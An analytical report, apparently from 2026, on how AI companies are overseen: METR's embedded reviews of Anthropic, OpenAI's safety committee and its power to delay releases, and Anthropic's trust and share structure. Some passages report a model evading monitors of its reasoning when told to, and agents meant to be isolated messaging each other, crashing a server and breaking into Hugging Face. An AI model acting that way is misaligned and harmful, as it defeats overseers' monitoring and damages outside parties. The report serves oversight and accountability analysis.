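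Anthropic pays for the work of Accenture, a consulting firm it named as an embedded evaluator in September. Stanciuc pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a shared fund or a government, but says that neither kind of funding exists yet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it also acknowledged that there are no standards for what these evaluators may see or how they should report it, whereas Regulation YY specifies whom a bank's risk officer reports to and how often.

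A deeper problem with calling any of this an audit is that, as Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), AI companies don't make the structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. A bank auditor can compare a loan book with a written limit, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might resist human control, so an evaluator must rely much more on judgement.

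### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. Much of it came from a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

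Even if 15 employees chosen at random all answered "no", as many as 18% of all staff could hold the opposite view, at the usual 95% confidence level. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

The disagreement over the August Risk Report was more serious. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor mattered because one of Anthropic's safety thresholds is two years of past progress in one year. Brinsa compared this wording with the private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we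 do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. That put Anthropic 1.5% below the threshold of two, a margin far too small to measure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It later made its own estimate from benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

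Anthropic had therefore understated the acceleration, though perhaps not by much. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published the results of its longer investigation. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*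 (2026) discloses. The company wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company sped up its research could help its competitors do the same, but Anthropic was deciding what to remove from an assessment of itself.

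Other reviews had far less redacted. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but made no redactions. METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The heavy cuts came when METR examined the speed of Anthropic's research, which is probably what Anthropic's competitors would most like to know.

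Under the terms it announced in October, Anthropic can no longer veto publication but can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, check the draft August report for omissions and excessive redactions, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest. Such a fast search of the company's records could help a human auditor but could not replace one, because Anthropic trained the model and chose its instructions.

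### What an evaluator without decision rights can change

METR can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. It can find errors in Anthropic's argument that the company can then correct, such as the miscounted survey answer it found in the May review. It can also tell the public that evidence is missing, because it negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them.

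Its greatest influence may be on people who do have decision rights. As the earlier example showed, a committee with a veto gets its way more often when it knows enough to judge a launch for itself. An honest evaluator could provide that knowledge to Anthropic's directors and trustees, who can see the full report instead of the redacted version if they insist. Politicians could also insist on seeing the full report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and suggested that members of Congress read the full report.

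But the information has to arrive in time. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it was assessing. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, that delay covered more than seven months of progress at the old rate. Embedded evaluators can follow a model during training, so they could shorten the gap, but only if decision-makers must wait for their opinion.

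A company can also withdraw access more easily from an outside evaluator than from an internal auditor with a legal right to it. During METR's investigation, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Outside evaluators depend on candid employees as well. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information. One of them said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR.

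## OpenAI's board committee with the power to halt a release

An outside evaluator such as METR can only try to persuade someone who has the right to stop a launch. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the clearest right to do so. Its members are a handful of part-time directors of the nonprofit that controls the company. Two state governments have put the committee's powers into agreements with OpenAI, so the company can't change them as easily as its own safety framework.

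### How the committee changed in 2024

OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after the company began training its next frontier model. The committee was at first only advisory and could not refuse a launch. Its members were four directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes before making recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to review his own management.

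The board rebuilt the committee that September, and Altman and the employees left it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

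OpenAI wrote in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay one until safety concerns were addressed. It was unclear whether the committee's four members could act alone. OpenAI also wrote that the committee would approve a single framework with success criteria for launches. But under the *Preparedness Framework* issued the following April, leadership makes the final decision on amendments unless the board reverses that decision.

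The directors set out the committee's authority in a resolution dated 15 September 2024. OpenAI had still not published it two years later.

### What the states wrote down

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of shares. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to object. Both agreed not to in return for commitments from OpenAI, which signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that sets out the board committee's powers.

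The broadest clause requires the for-profit company to sign a contract with the nonprofit that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That right has to match the committee's practice before the restructuring, but both the contract and the 2024 resolution are secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee must approve each launch or may only object to one. The difference matters a lot for part-time directors, who may be poorly informed. If their approval is required, they can hold up a launch until executives show them more evidence, but if they may only object, the launch can go ahead without it.

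The committee may also require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Executives therefore cannot answer every objection by pointing to a passed test, because the committee can refuse a product over a danger that nobody thought to write a threshold for. Kolter has taken a broad view of the job. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, quoted him as saying that the committee's concerns included chatbots' effect on people's mental health as well as catastrophic risks.

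Another clause requires OpenAI's directors, when deciding safety and security issues, to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) balance its public purpose against profit. The clause should protect a director who votes to delay a lucrative model from the complaint that the delay cost investors money.

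The duty still doesn't tell a director how to vote, because someone could sincerely believe that releasing a model sooner is better for humanity. The nonprofit also has a financial reason to prefer speed. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A director could easily reason that a richer charity would do more good, and so consider the money after all.

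The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit who has no seat on the company's board. He may attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. This clause doesn't entitle him to information that executives withhold from the directors. A separate clause could be more useful, because it requires the company to give the nonprofit free access to the employees, models and research that it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. On paper, the board could use this clause to get the committee its own engineers.

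The nonprofit must also notify California's Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority, though the memorandum doesn't specify how many days before. It must give at least 21 days' notice of a change of control or of the company's mission. The Attorney General can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine such a change. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes go to a San Francisco court. By contrast, OpenAI can change its *Frontier Governance Framework* and tell the public up to 30 days later.

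The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching commitments. Kathy Jennings, the state's Attorney General, said in Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* that she would sue if she had to. But neither agreement lets an attorney general veto a launch. The attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, but they would probably learn of it afterwards. California's memorandum requires senior executives to be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, but it sets no such meetings for the SSC.

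Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If so, they mainly protect the committee, by requiring OpenAI to notify two states before weakening it.

### Two formal requests for delay

In that same interview, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever intervened in a release. Six months later, he had to answer in court when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit brought by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk. According to the transcript of 12 May 2026, which Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, its questions or requests for more data before the final review had also delayed a model. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

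This is the best evidence that the committee affects when users get a model, but it comes only from the committee's chair. Outsiders don't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI fixed in the meantime.

The earlier arithmetic about clean records can also give a rough estimate of how strongly two delays suggest that the committee has real power. Suppose there were 20 launches. A strong committee that delays 10% of launches is about 18 times as likely to produce exactly two delays as a deferential one that delays 1%. But asking for a delay is much easier than refusing a release, so even a deferential committee might delay 5% of launches. The ratio then falls to about 1.5, which is very weak evidence. The length of the delays would be more informative than their number.

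Executives may have complied without pushback because they accepted the committee's right to insist, or because they would have agreed to a little more testing anyway. Kolter's testimony gives no example of the committee insisting on a delay that Altman was determined to avoid. When OpenAI's directors used their formal right to dismiss Altman in 2023, the dismissal did not last.

The informal delays may be better evidence of the committee's power than the formal ones. If a question from the committee delays a model, OpenAI is presumably waiting for the committee to finish its review before launching. The committee's approval would then be a real condition of release, at least for the launches Kolter had in mind.

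### Who cleared GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was an obvious case for the committee to examine closely because it was rated Critical for hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical document on the model's safety, states that a confidential report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This is the normal procedure under the *Preparedness Framework*.

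The SSC doesn't appear in that account of the decision. OpenAI also didn't mention the committee two days before the launch, when it explained why it had delayed parts of Astra's development. But in 2024 it announced that the committee had reviewed the safety results for o1, a far less capable model.

Kolter's testimony makes it likely that the committee reviewed Astra, and the committee may have caused some of the delay. There is no public evidence of what it asked for or whether it formally approved the launch. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, it again credited others, saying the concerns came from its researchers, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

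One of Astra's test results seems well suited to review by a committee that can look beyond thresholds. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. It said in its launch-day statement that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions, so executives had a reasonable case for releasing it, but a director could equally have argued for waiting until the monitors improved. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee debated this.

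### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test of their hacking ability. Astra was not one of them. Fortune (2026) reported that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, although each was meant to be working in isolation. Not For Private Gain compiled a chronology from OpenAI's disclosures, outside investigations and press reports.

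| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team noticed supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages but did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
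| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack, and only afterwards did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role |

OpenAI employees therefore had their first warning about two months before the company went public, and a more specific one 24 days before. There is no public record of anyone passing either warning to the SSC. OpenAI did say the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

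The news most likely never reached the directors. The responders didn't think the activity was serious enough to stop the test, so they had little reason to alert them. In that case, Kolter's right to see what the company's board sees wouldn't have helped. But the public evidence can't rule out that the committee knew about the warnings and let the tests resume, which would be a failure of judgement.

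The committee's powers arguably extended to these tests. Its right to halt a release did not apply, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. But under California's memorandum, the committee also oversees safety practices in model development and has a right to approve company actions on safety and security. Restarting a hacking test three days after the agents crashed a server seems to be such an action. Whether OpenAI needed the committee's approval on 7 July depends on the wording of the secret contract.

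The part-time directors could have asked which tests ran without monitoring, even if they couldn't reasonably be expected to hear about every crashed server. These tests did run without it, and a committee with even one full-time engineer might have found that gap without knowing about the messages or the crash. OpenAI could also agree in advance on certain events that staff must report to the chair within a day, such as a model gaining unauthorised internet access, so that telling him would not depend on whether the staff involved were worried.

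### The critics' assessment

When the agreements were new, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Calvin co-signed an assessment by Not For Private Gain that found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. OpenAI's nonprofit had hired people to give away money but had not yet appointed a chief executive. Calvin is not a neutral observer, since OpenAI had him subpoenaed at home while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. But OpenAI could easily answer the criticism by saying who works for the committee.

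The committee may have help that outsiders can't see. In 2024 OpenAI promised it regular contact with the company's safety and security teams, who know far more about the models than a newly hired assistant would. But those teams work for the executives whose decisions the committee reviews, so they are a poor substitute for its own staff.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had ten members in early September 2026, and all except Kolter were also directors of the for-profit company. The nine were supposed to supervise a company they also helped run. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was D'Angelo, a member of the committee since its creation, whose company Quora runs a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer. An independent risk officer at a bank would not normally have such a tie, though it doesn't show that D'Angelo has voted for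 a launch to help Quora.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics more to cite in *Musk v. Altman*. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and testified that the for-profit company was the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may have meant only that the company does the technical work. Even so, the description was odd, because the nonprofit's committee can halt the company's releases.

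Not For Private Gain went further and called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to consider only the mission on safety, based mainly on the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. This conclusion seems hasty, since a company can fail to notice a danger without ever weighing it against profit. The critics have a stronger case for asking OpenAI to publish the contract and explain which decisions count as "safety and security", because readers can't otherwise tell when OpenAI has bypassed the committee.

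### Paul Christiano and the one-year deadline

Paul Christiano, a specialist in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, joined the committee in September 2026. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

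In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. A director with these views seems less likely than most to approve a launch without proper scrutiny. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", though the committee has so far given outsiders very little to verify.

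Christiano's appointment also bears on OpenAI's promise to both states that, by late October 2026, a second director, in addition to Kolter, would serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. According to the Foundation's announcement, Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported instead that he was joining both boards, which would not have met the requirement.

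That satisfies Delaware, which asked for two directors without seats on the company's board. California's wording, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", is less clear. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count, and one of the existing members had to give up a seat on the company's board. Christiano counts if it means anyone serving when the deadline arrived. That looser reading serves the clause's purpose just as well, and a newcomer may be more independent than a director who has spent years on both boards.

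If the other three members have stayed, two of the committee's five members now have no vote on the company's board, up from one of four. Members with two sets of duties are still the majority.

OpenAI must also report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. It had not published the first report by early September 2026. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to disclose when the committee had delayed a model and what it knew before the break-in, but the memorandum doesn't require this. OpenAI writes the report itself and could describe its scientific and charitable work at length without mentioning the committee.

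### How the committee does on the four tests

OpenAI probably consults the committee before major launches, if Kolter's description of a "final review" is accurate. There is much less evidence that it does so for decisions made during training and testing, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can do serious harm before anyone proposes to release it.

The committee's weakest point is its knowledge, though this may be improving. Few corporate directors could question a technical report as well as Christiano can. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside groups would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. If the committee sees their findings before a launch, it could learn things that executives have missed or would rather not mention.

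The committee can also learn about problems from employees, but this source is more easily lost. In October, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed addressed a letter to the committee, among others. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account of why it dismissed them. But if employees are afraid to speak, for whatever reason, the committee will hear about fewer problems.

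The committee has a stronger right to refuse than any of the internal bodies described so far. California's memorandum gives the power to the committee itself, which settles the doubt the 2024 announcement left about the full board's role. Executives can't lawfully treat its refusal as advice, though they could still dispute whether a particular decision concerns safety and security. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in, showing that the state is willing to take the company to court.

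Kolter kept his post after making two formal requests for delay, which is mildly encouraging. But the memorandum protects the committee's authority much better than its members' positions. It names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring, and after that the chair can be any director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. If he refused to allow a release, the nonprofit's directors, including Altman, could apparently replace him without notifying California, because his successor would have the same powers. They would still have a legal duty to the mission, and an attorney general who learned of the replacement could ask a court whether they had met it.

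## The power to appoint directors and dismiss a chief executive

The nonprofit directors who could replace Kolter also choose the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, who can dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has the right to elect most of the board that oversees the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

These powers affect individual launches only indirectly. A trustee who thinks a model is dangerous has to persuade the directors to act or elect new ones. The directors then have to instruct the chief executive or appoint another, and by then users may have had the product for months. The powers work mainly by deterrence, because a chief executive who expects to be dismissed over a reckless launch has a reason not to propose it. Their effect therefore depends largely on whether the threat of dismissal is believable. OpenAI's directors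 dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023.

### Five days at OpenAI

A nonprofit board of six then controlled OpenAI. Its members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Natasha McCauley and Helen Toner. No investor had elected any of them, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. A majority of the six could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's consent.

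On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They also removed Brockman as chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Their only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision just before everyone else.

Brockman resigned the same day, and investors began pressing for Altman's return. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

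The directors could have refused to reinstate Altman. According to the employees' letter, they had said that allowing the company to collapse might be consistent with its mission. But the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit was in charge, leaving the board to govern an almost empty company. Late on 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

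Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out this kind of leverage, because the subordinate in it has no way to take the project and the staff to another company, which Altman was very nearly able to do.

The reversal also made later threats less believable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a board has a 50% chance of finding out about a launch it would oppose, would then dismiss the chief executive one time in ten, and could make the dismissal last half the time. The chief executive's risk of losing the job for good is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5%. If only one dismissal in ten would last, the risk falls to 0.5%. A board might therefore have more influence with a smaller sanction that it can enforce, such as withholding a bonus.

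### Two accounts of the cause

The people involved testified in *Musk v. Altman* in 2026. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) quoted former directors' testimony that they acted because of a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns for about a year. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

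In a video deposition covered by the local news site Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said that senior leaders had also brought concerns to the board, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said that after the dismissal, she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Her account of the calls is secondhand, so it is weaker evidence than her account of the board's own reasons.

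Sutskever and Murati both signed the 2023 employees' letter asking the directors to resign, but their later testimony supports those directors. However, both have since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI, which gives them a reason to be critical.

Altman says the directors handled a breakdown in relations badly. He has called the episode a failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included. When Musk's lawyer asked him in court whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so". The board that took over in 2023 hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

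The two accounts overlap. One of the directors' complaints concerned what Altman had told them about reviews by the Deployment Safety Board, the joint panel with Microsoft. A false statement about a safety review is dishonest even if the product turns out to be harmless, and directors can't judge a launch if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them about it. But nobody has produced evidence that the directors dismissed Altman to stop a particular product, so the episode is much better evidence of whether they could replace him than of whether replacing him would have changed the products users got.

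Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. The attempt to dismiss the chief executive may therefore have left the board less able to judge the risks of later models.

### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic had announced its trust two months before Altman's dismissal. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the arrangement, which the three helped design as the company's outside lawyers. The trust holds Class T stock, which carries almost no financial claim but lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The board had five seats at the time. The trustees could fill one at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money. When it announced the trust, Anthropic promised that the trustees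 would elect a majority of the board within four years.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to renewable one-year terms. Before each election they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, who can argue against a candidate but apparently can't block one.

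The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information or when providing it would clearly take disproportionate effort. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong.

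Anthropic's board now has seven seats, and the trust has had the right to fill four of them since February 2026. The directors named here were in office in early October, before the company sold shares to the public.

| Seats | Directors in early October 2026 | Who elected them | Who elects them after the public offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The trust | The trust |
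| Two | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Common shareholders | Shareholders generally, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote |
| One | Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders, mainly investors | The same general vote |

Anthropic (2026) says the trust appointed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, who joined the board in 2024. Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed in April 2026. Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, a former White House official, but loops worked out by elimination that it must have been the trust.

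Directors chosen by the trust seem to have held a majority of the board for only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and the trustees had the right to replace him but had not done so by 7 October. For more than four months, the board had three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but probably not in one on launching a model, so he would have won a tied vote on a launch.

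The trust also has limited influence over what the directors do once elected. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic, in its IPO filing, denies that the trustees have authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under rules that Anthropic has not disclosed. The lawyers who designed the trust mention only a right to advance notice. If the trust has a veto, it more likely covers events such as a sale of the company than an ordinary product launch.

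Two of the trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The committee gives these directors, whom the trust can remove, a regular opportunity to ask about models. There is no public record of the committee delaying a model or of the trust removing a director.

### Whether the trust is powerless

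The lawyers' description of the trust includes a large exception, which lets a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that because Anthropic had not disclosed how large the supermajority must be, a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach it. These investors might never need to vote, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers would avoid offending them. AI Lab Watch suspected that Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret because its terms were embarrassingly weak.

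The designers had explained the clause before this criticism appeared. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and argued that such experiments rarely come out right on the first try, so the company needed a way to repair it even if the trustees disagreed. Morley and colleagues described the clause as a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees. The required supermajority also rises as the trust gains power, which makes the trust harder to undo. These are decent reasons for having some failsafe, but they don't justify keeping the percentages secret, since Anthropic could have published them without weakening the clause.

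One reader of the post argued that "powerless" was far too strong, because law and politics constrain the powers of almost every institution. That reader saw less than a 5% chance that a simple majority of investors could override the trust. Another suggested that Anthropic might be hiding how strong the trust was, to avoid alarming investors who remembered the turmoil at OpenAI.

One objection to the view that OpenAI's old board was powerless is that prediction markets often put the chance of Altman's quick return below 50% in the days after his dismissal, so the board could have won in slightly different circumstances. This evidence seems weak, because the odds reflect what outsiders believed, and the people betting may not have known how strong Microsoft's position was. The board could still have improved its chances by explaining its reasons to the staff on the first day, which might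 have kept more of their support.

### What the public offering changed

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust will keep its right to elect and remove a majority of directors. Anthropic also created a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. Public buyers of ordinary shares share the other 49.9%.

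The founders keep these votes even if they part with almost all of their stock, and each has pledged to give away 80% of it. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control.

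AI Lab Watch's worry about Amazon and Google now looks much weaker. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters, according to the final prospectus as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The power to overrule the trust has moved to people inside Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders can overrule it if the employees join them. Employees have their own class of stock, which carries a vote on only a few specified matters.

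OpenAI's chief executive beat his board in 2023 with the help of his staff. At Anthropic, the founders and staff could apparently weaken the trust by voting together. Employees who care about safety might refuse. But they might also own a lot of stock and trust the founders more than trustees they seldom meet, and so side with the founders, much as OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive. The founders and staff would at least have to act openly, because a listed company would find it difficult to hide such a change from shareholders.

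The trust may also not fully control its majority. Zinner noted that one of its four seats requires additional approval. If someone outside the trust can withhold that approval, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats on their own.

The trustees are also closer to management than their lack of a financial stake suggests. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He may have been entirely independent while he served, but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. The risk directors at HBOS had the same reason to stay on good terms with the lending divisions.

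The trustees must also give the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, Daniela Amodei, advance notice of new appointments. Nasdaq, where the shares trade, normally requires such a committee to be independent but exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board, which allows an executive to sit on the committee.

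In October the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They can judge a chief executive's honesty, which was the issue at OpenAI, but they would depend heavily on information from Anthropic or its outside evaluators to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

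### Companies where the founders' votes settle it

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and holds a majority of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Meta's directors have the formal power to dismiss him, but he could then elect directors who would reinstate him. Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. A safety committee at either company can succeed only by persuading the founder or by handling decisions he doesn't care about.

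At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes, but the chief executive is Sundar Pichai. They could replace him over a product they thought dangerous, or for being too cautious, and no outside shareholder could stop them.

One safety advantage of founders' voting control is that a founder who wants to delay a profitable model can ignore shareholders who object, whereas an ordinary chief executive might lose the job. Anthropic makes this argument for its founders, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This advantage lasts only as long as the founders want to be careful, and outsiders have no vote if that changes.

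### What public benefit status lets anyone enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must balance that purpose with the interests of shareholders and of people the company materially affects. OpenAI's agreements with two states impose a stricter duty on safety and security.

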